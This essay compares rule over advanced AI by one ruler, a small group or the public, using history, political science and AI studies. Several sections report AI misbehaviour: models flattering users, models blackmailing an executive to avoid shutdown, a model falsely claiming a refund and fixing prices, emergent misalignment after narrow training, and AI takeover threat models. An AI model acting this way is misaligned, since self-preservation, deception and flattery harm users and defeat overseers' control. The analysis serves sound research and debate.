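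cousin_it doubts that the 1% would arrive. Rich societies could easily prevent a lot of homelessness today and don't, which suggests a low upper limit on how good people are by nature. A ruler wealthy enough to support some favourite creatures might also create new ones instead of keeping us. And a ruler who does mean well may have an ideology or a religion to impose, and could order conversion therapy for gay people and call it help. Goodwill is therefore weak protection unless the ruler also defers to people's own view of what is good for them.

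The stronger claim, that rulers would grow morally, has a different problem. One reader of the debate thought that comfort makes people complacent and that moral progress usually comes from hardship they didn't choose. The reader imagined a three-year-old who gets whatever they ask an AI for and faces only the challenges they request. There is little reason to expect such a child to become a good adult. The same reader objected that Herd seems to rely on the ruler eventually asking for help to become wiser, when the ruler might first ask for some other change that makes that request very unlikely.

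Waiting longer doesn't solve this. Suppose that each year a ruler has a 1% chance of beginning lasting moral growth and a 3% chance of making a lasting change for the worse. Over enough centuries one of the two is almost certain to happen, but the chance that it is the good one is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, however long the ruler lives. Herd's view therefore depends on good changes being more likely than bad ones, as well as on plenty of time.

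Another reader pointed out that many people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them, so a dictator might reshape culture to keep everyone's good opinion. Herd answered that this pressure is much milder than the fear of torture, and that the easiest way to be liked is to give people what they want. He added that a ruler could instead have the AI make everyone admire him. Herd thought this needn't be very harmful in itself, but few people who object to domination would agree.

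How much of this applies to a small group depends on whether its members are safe from one another. Rival rulers with separate AI systems would still have the fears that Herd blames for past cruelty. Cousin_it expects those who spend least on ordinary people to win. If the members shared one AI system that refused to help any of them against the others, they might be as secure as a sole ruler, and one exceptionally bad member might pose less risk than an exceptionally bad sole ruler would.

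### Experiments on power

No experiment has tested the effects of absolute, secure power. Researchers have studied people who held a little power for an hour or who held a job for some years, and none of those people could expect to keep their position forever.

The best studies assign power at random, so that differences in behaviour can't come from who wanted it. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, had leaders divide real money between themselves and their followers. Leaders could choose options that gave them more but reduced the group's total. In a first study with 478 participants, leaders chose these antisocial options more often when they had more followers and when they had more freedom to choose. A second study, with 240 participants, followed leaders over repeated decisions. People who had scored as more honest behaved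 better at first, but power corrupted them too. Corruption was highest among powerful leaders with high testosterone, but this finding needs more confirmation than the main one because only some of the 240 participants were leaders.

These leaders had complete control over the payouts, so fear of overthrow can't explain why they took more. That counts against the idea that insecurity is the main cause of corruption. But every extra payment to a follower still cost the leader money, and Herd's ruler would hardly notice the cost.

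*Power Corrupts, But Control Does Not* (Cislak, Cichocka and colleagues, 2018) fits Herd's view better. It separates power over other people from control over one's own life, using three surveys of 793, 445 and 557 people. Those who reported more power over others tended to be more aggressive and exploitative, while those who reported more control over their own lives tended to be less so. A sole ruler would have the greatest possible amount of both. The surveys can't show which effect would be stronger, or even whether the feelings of power and control caused the behaviour.

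There is also evidence that people in power behave worse when they feel threatened. *When the Boss Feels Inadequate* (Fast and Chen, 2009) found in four studies that powerful people became more aggressive when they felt incompetent. The aggression disappeared when the researchers boosted participants' sense of self-worth. A ruler who depended on a superintelligence for every decision might feel inadequate even when safe from rebels.

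Many other studies give people only a feeling of power. In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues asked some participants to write about a time when they had power and others to write about an ordinary day. Each could then take up to 10 points from a shared pool. Those who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points. Among those who had written about power, people who cared little about being moral took about 7.5, and people who cared a lot took about 5.5. If that is right, power brings out differences between people more than it corrupts them all, and it matters a great deal who gets it.

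Psychologists have become wary of brief exercises like this one. The best-known failure is "power posing". Carney, Cuddy and Yap (2010) reported, from 42 participants, that standing in an expansive posture raised testosterone and made people take more risks. Ranehill and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with 200 people, who said they felt more powerful but showed no change in hormones or risk-taking. Writing about past power is a different exercise and might have real effects, but those effects would be poor evidence of how decades of rule change a person.

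### Would an AI adviser correct a ruler?

Herd's hopes depend partly on AI giving the ruler honest advice. Courtiers flatter rulers because they fear them or want something, and a loyal AI system has neither motive. But developers can accidentally train a system to flatter, because they train it partly on what users like, and users like agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after the model began praising almost anything users told it.

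*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including some that involved deceiving or harming others. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted that model more.

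In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people talk about politics with chatbots. Participants preferred the chatbots that agreed with them, and short conversations with these chatbots left them with more extreme views and more certainty. They judged the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones heavily biased. A ruler who reacted the same way might replace an honest adviser, believing the adviser was biased.

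These findings are about ordinary users and models that are already old, and a superintelligence may be much better at telling truth from flattery. A ruler might then have to ask for flattery and would remember having asked, which might discourage some people. But the request could be indirect. One commenter imagined a ruler who insists that a good world has no torture, only "incentives", and then asks the AI to rephrase this so that it feels better.

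cousin_it thinks rulers wouldn't accept an adviser that second-guessed them in the first place. He cites the US government's demand in early 2026 that Anthropic drop its limits on military use. That dispute was about what the AI would do rather than what it would say, so it is weak evidence of a taste for flattery. It does show that a government may object when its AI system can refuse.

An obedient AI will correct its controller's factual mistakes, since few people want to be wrong about how many will die in a famine, but it has no similar reason to correct a ruler who knows the number and doesn't mind. In *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)*, MacAskill argues that, at least when giving political advice, AI systems should do more than serve their users' narrow self-interest, and should nudge people to act on the better side of their nature. Such an adviser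 would not be fully obedient, and its developers would influence the ruler through it. A reader of the debate between Herd and cousin_it remarked that the AI could as easily steer a ruler towards Confucianism or Scientology as towards concern for everyone's welfare.

### Is human takeover worse than AI takeover?

AI takeover is a benchmark for how bad control by a single ruler might be. In the paper introduced earlier, Davidson doubts the assumption, common among people who worry about AI, that any human in charge would be much better than a machine. The argument begins with the claim that future AI systems will probably meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person does.

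He bases this on how humans and AI systems acquire their values. Evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty in humans, and people still often gain from both when nobody is watching. Developers can choose an AI system's training data, monitor its actions and some of its thinking, and reward it for kindness far more often than people are rewarded for it in ordinary life. Davidson also expects a powerful AI system to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, though a ruler who took AI advice could avoid them too.

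### What a takeover would reveal

Davidson asks only about the people and AI systems that would take over, so the takeover is evidence about them. He first illustrates this with two bell curves, one for people and one for AI systems, showing how good their values might be. The curve for AI is wider because nobody knows much about the values future AI systems will have.

As an invented example, suppose people's values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, AI systems' values average 1 with a standard deviation of 3, and only those below −1 would seize power. The people who seize power then average −1.5, and the AI systems that do so average −2.8. AI systems are better than people on average, but the ones that seize power are worse because more of them fall far below −1.

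Davidson then says this isn't quite right, because an AI system could lack the restraints that would keep it from seizing power, such as a willingness to accept correction, and still have good aims. Developers might teach a system to care about people but fail to teach it to let them stay in charge. He thinks people who seize power are likely to be self-obsessed and callous, so seizing power is stronger evidence about a person's other values than about an AI system's.

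The numbers can be adjusted to reflect this by keeping the same two curves but assuming that the least cooperative 1% of people and of AI systems seize power. If the correlation between cooperativeness and good values is 0.7 for people and 0.3 for AI systems, the people who seize power average about −1.9 and the AI systems about −1.4, so human takeover is worse. The order reverses if the correlation for AI systems is above about 0.36. Davidson's conclusion therefore depends on whether an AI system that refuses correction is also likely to have bad aims, and nobody knows how to measure that yet.

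Davidson gives one consideration in favour of a human ruler, and it agrees with Herd. Callous people often treat others badly to get something, and a ruler with secure power and unlimited wealth would have less to gain by it. This doesn't apply to people who enjoy cruelty for its own sake.

### Replies on LessWrong

After reading Davidson's paper, one commenter on LessWrong thought human takeover would be better in expectation, but was very uncertain. Critics focused on how developers train AI. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, thought Davidson would be right if developers stuck to training on human text plus a little feedback. But he expected them to rely more and more on rewarding systems for results, which he thought would make good values much harder to instil.

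Davidson had raised a similar worry. He expects future systems to get most of their later training from automated tasks such as programming, which reward whatever completes the task. A system trained that way might use the future for something with hardly any value to people. He suggests training programming systems in a virtual company with colleagues and customers, and sometimes checking how the systems treat them.

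Another commenter rejected Davidson's belief that AI systems will have goals people can recognise. Researchers have trained networks to find tumours, only to discover that the networks had learned to find the rulers photographed beside them. That mistake was easy to describe, but the commenter expected more complex systems to have much stranger goals. A defender replied that a system can learn the wrong goal and still have one that human concepts describe, so the example counts more against developers' ability to control AI than against Davidson's belief.

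The commenters disagreed most about extinction. One argued that almost nobody wants humanity to die out, whereas many strange goals would lead an AI system to kill everyone as a side effect. Another argued that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them, and that someone like Hitler, with AI to replace anyone he disliked, might kill over 95% of the world. The reply was that even then the survivors might one day improve things, while extinction removes that chance.

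They also disagreed about whether a ruler would want human company. One side held that most desires beyond physical needs involve other people, such as the desire to be loved or feared. The other side expected AI companions to be funnier, kinder and more attractive than human ones, so a ruler might not miss people. Even a ruler who did want human subjects might want them afraid, so being wanted would not guarantee them good treatment.

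### Are AI systems really kinder than people?

In his January 2025 paper, Davidson described the AI systems of the time as humble, cooperative and kind. A commenter on LessWrong guessed from simulated tests that Claude was probably more altruistic than the median Western person, and that other models were about the same or slightly worse. But the models had nothing to gain or lose in those tests, and people also talk more generously than they act.

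Later tests gave models something closer to a stake in the outcome. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put 16 models in invented companies where they could read staff emails. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The scenario left few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. But the result shows that a model that is gentle in conversation can act ruthlessly under pressure.

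In early 2026 Andon Labs, which tests AI systems in simulated businesses, had Claude Opus 4.6 run vending machines with instructions to do whatever it took to make money. *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model falsely told a customer it had sent a refund, and organised price-fixing with competitors. The model may have guessed that the customers weren't real. Still, a human manager with the same instructions might well have done the same, and Davidson's premise requires AI systems to behave better than such a manager.

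Narrow training can also undo a model's kind behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the model then gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. This weakens the idea that a system's cooperativeness and its other values would fail separately. If the same bad training tends to damage both, an AI takeover would be stronger evidence of bad aims, and the correlation in the earlier calculation would be higher.

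None of these systems had seized power, so the evidence concerns AI systems in general rather than the ones that would. It makes Davidson's starting premise less certain, but it doesn't show that people are better, because nobody has given a large sample of people the same tests, and many people blackmail and cheat.

### When a sole ruler might be the lesser evil

The comparison matters in practice because a sole ruler might end the race that makes AI takeover likely. Suppose a future under broad control is worth 1 and one under AI takeover is worth 0. If a sole ruler would lose 10% of the value but remove the takeover risk, single-ruler control would be better whenever that risk was above 10%. If a 5% risk remained under the ruler, the threshold would rise to 14.5%. If the ruler would lose 90% of the value, the threshold would be at least 90%.

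A single ruler probably wouldn't remove most of the risk of AI takeover. Foreign rivals would probably keep racing after a coup in one country. A society in which someone could stage an AI-enabled coup would probably also have neglected the security and audits that protect against AI takeover. And if Davidson is right that human takeover would be at least as bad as AI takeover, even a very high risk of AI takeover wouldn't justify putting one person in charge.

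## What past regimes show about rule by one, few and many

Nobody has held the power that a sole ruler with advanced AI would have, so the nearest evidence comes from past governments. Political scientists have compared several hundred autocracies and found measurable differences between rule by one person, by a party and by a group of officers. But all those governments depended on soldiers, workers and taxpayers. A finding about them is useful here only if its causes would still operate once rulers no longer needed these people.

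### How autocracies differ

Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, identified 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They classified most of them by who controlled policy, the choice of leaders and the security forces. In dominant-party regimes, a ruling party held this control and could at times restrain the leader. In military regimes, the officers held it as a group, and in personalist regimes, one man and those around him held it. They class Idi Amin's rule in Uganda as personalist, even though he was a general, because he kept most of the army out of decisions.

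Personalist rulers had the most to fear from losing power. After losing it, 69% went into exile, went to prison or died violently, compared with 37% of the leaders of dominant-party regimes. Monarchs were the most secure in power, but even they had about a 5% chance of losing the throne each year, not counting natural deaths and foreign invasions. Over ten years, that adds up to a 40% chance. The data therefore include few rulers, if any, who could feel as secure as a ruler nobody could overthrow.

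Force ended more than 80% of the personalist regimes, while military regimes more often gave up power through elections or changes to the rules. Democracy followed fewer than one in five of the regimes that force brought down, but nearly three-quarters of those that ended without force. Geddes and colleagues didn't control for other differences between the countries, so personal rule may not have caused all of these differences in outcome. In a later book chapter, *Why Dictatorships Fall* (2018), they found that personal rule makes party-led regimes less durable and military-led ones more durable. They also found that a regime is especially likely to fall into crisis when a dictator who held great personal power dies.

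### Wars and mass killing

In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks examines which autocracies start military conflicts with other countries. She argues that insiders in some dictatorships can hold a leader to account for a foolish war. Civilian officials restrain a leader more than the officers in a junta do, because they are more sceptical of military force. A personalist ruler faces no insiders who can hold him to account, and people who are quick to use force may be more likely to become personalist rulers.

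She found that civilian regimes with powerful insiders were no more belligerent overall than democracies, while juntas and personalist rulers started more conflicts. Juntas may have done so partly because officers more often take power in countries with threatening neighbours. Personalist rulers may start some wars out of fear, since a leader who expects prison or death after losing power has a reason to gamble on a victory abroad.

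Democracies have murdered far fewer people than autocracies. In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments killed nearly 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle, and he attributed only about 2 million of these to democracies. Some of his figures are much too high, especially the 62 million for the Soviet Union, but no plausible correction would reverse the comparison.

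In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003), Barbara Harff examined 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. She looked at whether each one led to genocide or mass political killing, rather than relying on death tolls, and found that 35 did. Other things equal, this was about three and a half times as likely under an autocracy as under a democracy, and about two and a half times as likely if the ruling elite had an ideology that marked some group as an enemy or as worthless. The results show how dangerous autocracy is in a crisis. They are weaker evidence about calm periods, and the study did not compare rule by one person with rule by several.

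There is less evidence comparing rule by one with rule by a few. Erica Frantz and colleagues (2020) found in *Personalization of Power and Repression in Dictatorships* that repression tends to increase as a dictator gains personal power. But many of the worst killings are hard to assign to either category. Stalin and Mao each dominated a huge party, and the party's officials carried out their policies. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) point out in *The Personalist Penalty* that the standard measures disagree about whether Mao's rule was personalist. A handful of regimes account for most of the deaths, so how two or three of them are classified could decide whether rule by one looks deadlier than rule by a few.

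### Growth, and how widely it varies

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), by Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, estimates that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20% in the long run. The paper uses data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. It compares countries that became democratic with those that didn't, and allows for the economic slump that often comes before a change of regime.

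Blattman and colleagues used the same method but divided the autocracies into two groups. Average growth was 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.31% in autocracies where institutions such as a party restrained the leader, and 1.37% in personalist autocracies. Over fifty years, a country growing at the institutional autocracies' rate would become nearly 60% richer than one growing at the personalist rate. The slower growth under personal rule was statistically significant in only three of their seven main comparisons, because the available measures of personal rule agree poorly with one another. Their more reliable result is that where autocracies did worse than democracies, the personalist ones were responsible.

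Autocracies also differ from one another in ways that averages don't show. *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* (Knutsen, 2018) used data from more than 180 states, going back to 1789, and found that growth varied more among autocracies than among democracies. It also found that single-party regimes grew faster than personalist regimes and monarchies.

One explanation is that an autocrat's personal abilities and choices matter more than a democratic leader's. Jones and Olken (2005) tested this in *Do Leaders Matter?* by studying 57 leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Growth changed noticeably after the deaths of autocrats, especially those who had faced few constraints, but not after the deaths of democratic leaders. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation difference in leader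 quality changes annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points.

This agrees with Plato's claim that concentrated power makes good results better and bad results worse. But autocracies are also more likely to be poor or to depend on oil, and both make growth erratic whoever is in charge. People may also give dictators credit for booms that would have happened anyway. Easterly and Pennings mention the *New York Times* obituary of Deng Xiaoping, which said he had "nourished an economic boom".

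### Did a few do better than one?

Rule by a few seems to have led to better results on growth and war than rule by one when the few could restrain or replace their leader. In *Making Autocracy Work* (2007), Besley and Kudamatsu argue that autocracies succeed when the group that chooses the leader can remove a bad one without losing its own hold on power. They found that successful autocracies changed leaders more often than unsuccessful ones. A personalist ruler's associates can't remove him as easily, because they may lose power with him.

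Blattman and colleagues count rule by a "small elite" as personalist, along with rule by one person. The autocracies that performed better in their study usually had a large party, a legislature or an organised army, so the leader needed many people's cooperation. A closed council of nine people who ran the world's AI with no party beneath them might resemble the personalist regimes more than the better-performing ones. It is also uncertain whether personalist rule causes worse performance, since strongmen may take over mainly in countries whose institutions have already failed.

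A ruling group's power to check its leaders may do nothing to protect people outside the group. Geddes and colleagues classify South Africa before 1994 as an oligarchy because it chose its leaders in competitive elections but denied most of the population the vote. Although white voters could remove a prime minister, apartheid lasted for more than forty years.

### Olson's stationary bandit

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), Mancur Olson compares two kinds of bandit to offer one explanation of why a selfish ruler might treat people fairly well. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, so people have no reason to produce more than they can hide. If a bandit settles down and keeps others out, he can take part of what people produce every year. He then gains by leaving them enough to make work worthwhile, and by paying for roads and protection that make them richer.

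If a ruler takes half of all income, he will build a $1 million road that raises total income by $3 million, because he receives $1.5 million of the increase. He won't build a $1 million road that raises income by only $1.5 million, because he would get back just $750,000, even though the country would gain. A majority that rules through elections would build the second road as long as its members received more than two-thirds of the benefit, through lower taxes or higher earnings. Olson expects a majority to rule better than a dictator because its members also earn their living in the economy they tax.

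His account also explains why insecure rulers do so much damage. A dictator who expects to lose power next year gains more by seizing a factory today than by leaving it running and taxing it. The account also suggests that several rulers could be worse than one if each taxed people separately. If several barons each charged a toll on the same river, each would ignore how much his toll reduced trade for the others. If they set one toll together, they would take that loss into account.

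### Selectorate theory

In *The Logic of Political Survival*, Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues (2003) call everyone with a formal role in choosing the leader the "selectorate". The "winning coalition" is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. A leader can reward the coalition with private goods, such as money and jobs, or with public goods, such as clean water and safe streets. Private goods go only to supporters, so each supporter's share shrinks as the coalition grows, whereas public goods benefit everyone whatever the coalition's size.

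In an invented example, a country has a million people and its ruler has $1 billion to spend. If all of it goes to public goods, each person gets benefits worth $4,000 to them. The first dollars do the most good, and a quarter of the money provides half of that benefit. If a share *s* goes to public goods and the ruler's coalition has *W* members, each member gets $1 billion × (1 − *s*)/*W* in private rewards, plus public goods worth $4,000 × √*s*. To make each member as well off as possible, the ruler chooses *s* = (*W*/500,000)². The share spent on public goods therefore rises as the coalition grows, and reaches 100% when the coalition includes half the population.

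| Supporters needed | Spending on public goods | Private reward per supporter | Value of public goods to each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.40 | $100 million | $0.08 |
| 1,000 | $4,000 | $1 million | $8 |
| 100,000 | $40 million | $9,600 | $800 |
| 250,000 | $250 million | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| 500,000 | $1 billion | Nothing | $4,000 |

Ten supporters would each rather have $100 million than better drains, so outsiders get almost nothing. Replacing them with a thousand supporters makes an outsider better off by only about $8. The large gains come when supporters make up a substantial part of the population. On this theory, ordinary people benefit much less when a council replaces one ruler than when the public replaces a council. The theory can still explain why party-states often do better than personalist regimes, if party leaders need the cooperation of many more people than personalist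 rulers do.

Real rulers don't have to spend the whole budget on their supporters. If a challenger would choose a new coalition of 1,000 from a selectorate of a million, each current supporter has roughly a one in a thousand chance of a place in it. Supporters will then stay loyal for much less than $1 million each, and the ruler can keep the rest.

Clarke and Stone (2008) found that much of the original statistical support for the theory disappears after properly correcting for how democratic a country is. Geddes and colleagues agree that the people whose support a dictator needs are central, but they think the interests those people represent matter more than their number. Two equally large coalitions of officers from different ethnic groups might govern very differently.

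### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

In the 2026 debate described earlier, Herd argued that secure power would improve most rulers, and cousin_it replied with historical cases. One was Leopold II, a constitutional king in Belgium and the absolute ruler of the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. During his reign, Belgium restricted child labour and gave all adult men the vote, although some men had more votes than others. In the Congo, his officials and the companies he licensed took hostages and mutilated and killed people to force villages to collect rubber. Nobody counted the dead, but many historians think millions died.

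Bueno de Mesquita has used the same case as evidence for selectorate theory. Leopold needed the support of parliament and voters in Belgium, but in the Congo he needed only the men who collected his rubber. His character was the same in both places, so it can't explain the difference in how they were governed. But parliament and ministers made most Belgian policy, so Belgium's reforms show how well others could restrain him rather than how well he behaved when he depended on them.

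Herd replies that Leopold wanted the money from rubber, and that a ruler with AI wouldn't need to mistreat anyone to get rich. That is true of rubber, but the case still shows what can happen when a ruler wants something and nobody can stop him from hurting people to get it. After an international campaign, the Belgian parliament took over the colony from Leopold in 1908. The worst abuses decreased, but forced labour continued for decades under an elected government that the Congolese had no part in choosing.

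### Famine in India and China

cousin_it also pointed out that India had repeated famines under British rule and none after independence. The economist Amartya Sen made this comparison famous. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he writes that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. A famine rarely threatens more than a tenth of the population, so a government that wants to prevent one usually can, for example by paying people to work on public projects so that they can buy food. Elections and a free press give it a strong reason to do so. During a severe drought in 1973, the Indian state of Maharashtra employed nearly five million people in this way.

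The contrast was less sudden than cousin_it suggested. India had no major famine between about 1908 and 1943, while still under British rule. By then, officials had adopted Famine Codes that set out when to start relief work, and railways could bring in food. But those protections depended on officials choosing to use them. In 1943 the government of Bengal did not declare a famine under the Codes, and two to three million people died.

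China was also free of foreign control when it had the largest famine of the century, which killed between 16 and 45 million people during Mao's Great Leap Forward, from 1959 to 1961. That supports Sen's emphasis on elections and newspapers over national independence. But democracy didn't prevent less visible deaths in India. Drèze and Sen calculated in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that India's ordinary death rate, which was higher than China's, caused more extra deaths every eight years than the famine had in total. Voters punish a government for a sudden disaster more reliably than for ordinary malnutrition and disease.

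### Serfdom, and people whom nobody needed

Herd uses Russian serfdom to argue that most cruelty in the past had a practical purpose. He thinks nobles exploited their serfs mainly to stay rich and keep up with one another, and that few tormented them for pleasure. He admits that his knowledge of the period comes from asking AI models, but historical research supports part of his argument. In *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom*, Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2018) found that abolition in 1861 raised farm output, industrial output and peasants' nutrition. So serfdom made the country as a whole poorer, but landowners kept it because they received much of what serfs produced.

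Russian serfs had little protection from sadistic nobles, though such nobles may have been rare. In 1768 a court convicted the noblewoman Darya Saltykova of killing 38 serfs, after officials had ignored complaints for years. But Russia had tens of thousands of serf owners, so each sadistic owner had power over a much smaller part of the population than a sadistic sole ruler would have.

Serfdom is also a case where one ruler did better than a few. Tsar Alexander II freed the serfs although many landowners objected. He did so partly to avoid a revolt. In 1856 he told nobles in Moscow that it would be better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to abolish itself from below. A ruler with an automated army would not have that reason for reform.

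cousin_it expects a ruler with AI to have no use for most people, as American settlers had little use for Native Americans. California is a particularly bleak example. Madley (2016), in *An American Genocide*, estimates that its Native population fell from about 150,000 in 1846 to 30,000 in 1873. Disease and hunger caused many of the deaths, but an elected state government also paid militias to hunt and kill people. Majority rule among the settlers gave no protection to people whom they excluded and didn't need.

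Herd answers that the settlers wanted land, whereas an AI-powered ruler could get enough resources without taking anyone's land. A ruler who could settle other planets might leave people's farms alone. Before that became possible, though, the ruler's machines would need land and energy on Earth that people were also using.

### Soviet and Maoist planning

Herd blames bad information for many of the deaths under dictatorships. In one of his examples, a regional party chief in Ryazan promised Khrushchev to triple meat production in 1959. Officials met the target by slaughtering breeding animals and dairy cows, which ruined production in later years. Mao's campaign to kill sparrows, which ate insects as well as grain, was a similar mistake. A superintelligent adviser might have predicted both results.

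The Great Leap famine partly supports Herd. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015), Meng, Qian and Yared found that rural areas had enough food on average to avoid mass starvation. The state set its grain quotas from expected harvests and couldn't adjust them when harvests fell short, so more people died in regions that produced more food per person. Better information and a more flexible system might have saved many lives.

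But Mao had some accurate information and acted against it. In July 1959 his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap in a private letter to him. Mao dismissed Peng and began a campaign against people who agreed with Peng, and the government returned to more radical policies. China exported about four million tonnes of grain that year. The dismissal and the campaign gave officials even stronger reasons to hide bad news, so Mao's intolerance of criticism was partly why he was ill-informed.

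Many Soviet deaths had little to do with ignorance. In 1937 and 1938, Stalin's police executed about 680,000 people, many of them to fill quotas that the leadership had set and later raised. Fear of conspiracy and war explains part of this. A truly secure ruler might not have that fear, but Stalin had it even though he had no serious rival by 1937. His case suggests that a ruler can keep killing people he imagines are enemies long after he has defeated his rivals.

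### What carries over to rule with AI

If AI systems did the work of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, a ruler's winning coalition could shrink almost to nothing. In the worked example, the ruler would not need to buy anyone's support and could spend the whole billion dollars as he liked. According to selectorate theory, he would have no political reason to provide public goods. The theory doesn't predict whether he would provide them anyway, because it explains what leaders do to stay in power, and he would stay in power whatever he did.

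Olson's theory is also much less reassuring if people produce almost none of a ruler's income. A secure ruler would still have reason to plan decades ahead, but he would build power stations and ports for his machines rather than schools and clinics, which would no longer increase his income. Kulveit and colleagues observe that past social systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they still relied on people. Without that reliance, a very bad government might last indefinitely.

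Results vary more when one person rules with few constraints, and this finding seems the most likely to still hold with advanced AI. AI might reduce the part of this variation that comes from economic incompetence, but differences in what rulers want would have greater effects. The danger from hatred and ideology also remains. In 1942 a German general in occupied Poland, Curt von Gienanth, objected that removing Jewish workers would damage war production. Himmler rejected the objection, the army removed the general from his post, and the murders continued despite the urgent need for labour. A ruler with AI wouldn't have that need.

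People suffered most in places such as the Congo, Bengal and California, where those in power neither answered to them nor needed them alive and well. This pattern would also partly hold with advanced AI. Greater wealth would remove some motives for taking from people without power, but it wouldn't give anyone a duty to rescue them. Broad control carries this risk too, because a public that controlled AI could exclude foreigners or digital minds, as settlers excluded Native Californians.

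Evidence from past regimes is a weaker guide to rule with advanced AI where it depends on scarcity, ignorance or fear. Growth may have been slower under personalist rulers because investors feared that the ruler would seize their property, which would matter less if the ruler already owned the machines that ran the economy. Famines caused by false reports should become rare if rulers want the truth. Repression might also decrease if rulers stopped fearing for their lives. These changes support Herd's view that past dictators make a future one look worse than he would be.

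Some reassuring evidence is weaker for the same reasons. Party-states have sometimes governed about as well as democracies by measures such as growth, but their leaders needed healthy workers and cooperative officials. A party that needed neither might not provide schools and hospitals. Democracies' good record may also be partly due to their governments' need for workers and soldiers.

History can't show whether complete security would make rulers kinder, because every ruler in the data could lose power. It also can't show how often a sole ruler of the whole world would use violence. Weeks's findings on war would still matter while rival states existed, but a ruler with no rivals could use force only against his own subjects.

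The advantage of a few rulers over one is also uncertain. Members of a party's top body could restrain a leader because each had allies, offices or troops that the leader couldn't easily replace. Members of a council that controlled AI might have nothing comparable unless the systems obeyed only joint orders.

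## How well the public would use control over AI

Democracies have a better record than dictatorships on famine and mass killing, but that record comes from governments that needed workers and soldiers, and no public has ever directed advanced AI. How well the public would do depends partly on how it made decisions. Voters could leave AI to an elected government or vote on the rules directly, a few hundred citizens chosen by lot could write the rules, or the state could own the systems on the public's behalf.

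### Who sets the agenda, and who can say no

| Form of control | Who usually sets the agenda | Who can veto | What protects minorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected government | Ministers and party leaders | Courts, a second chamber, voters at the next election | Constitutional rights |
| Citizens' assembly | The government that convenes it | The same government, or voters in a referendum | A balanced membership with time to hear everyone |
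| Public vote on the rules AI follows | Whoever writes the questions | Whoever has to carry out the result | A requirement for support from several groups |
| Public ownership | Managers, and the ministers who appoint them | The government, as owner | Only the general law |

The public rarely sets the agenda under any of these arrangements, and its decisions often don't bind anyone. In 2016 the Irish parliament asked an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge to consider abortion, among other subjects. Most members favoured legalising it. Their work led to a referendum in 2018, so voters rather than the government made the final decision, and they agreed with the assembly by a two-thirds majority. France's climate assembly had less influence. President Macron promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others.

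Facebook once let its users vote on its policies, but the result was binding only if 30% of them took part. In 2012 about 670,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed the company's proposed changes. A binding result required about 300 million voters, so Facebook made the changes anyway and stopped holding votes.

Public ownership can also leave the public with little say. Norway's government owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor but leaves commercial decisions to the board. An elected government with clear legal powers over AI therefore looks better than the alternatives, provided it can resist the AI companies. Many of the 350 experts who answered a 2026 survey by the Council on Foreign Relations feared that these companies would gain power over the governments that are supposed to oversee them.

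### Trials of public input

In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked 1,002 American adults what principles a chatbot should follow. Participants could vote on short statements and add their own, and they cast 38,252 votes (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275, and turned the most widely accepted of these into a "constitution" for training a model.

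To prevent a majority from imposing its views, software sorted participants by how they voted and found two opinion groups. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other, and the cut-off was about 0.72. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, it would score 0.38 and fail, even though about three-quarters of all participants agreed with it.

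*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of majority rule, which is a little unfair because a bare majority wasn't enough. But the scoring protects only minorities large enough for the software to find. If a religious minority made up 3% of each group, and all its members rejected a statement that everyone else accepted, the statement would still score 0.94.

The researchers then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on the public's constitution did as well as the other on language and maths tests and showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights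 from this research.

So public input doesn't have to make a model worse. But Huang and colleagues didn't ask participants what to do when two principles conflict, and left that to the model. Most hard political decisions are about such conflicts. The sample also excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, though it will affect them too.

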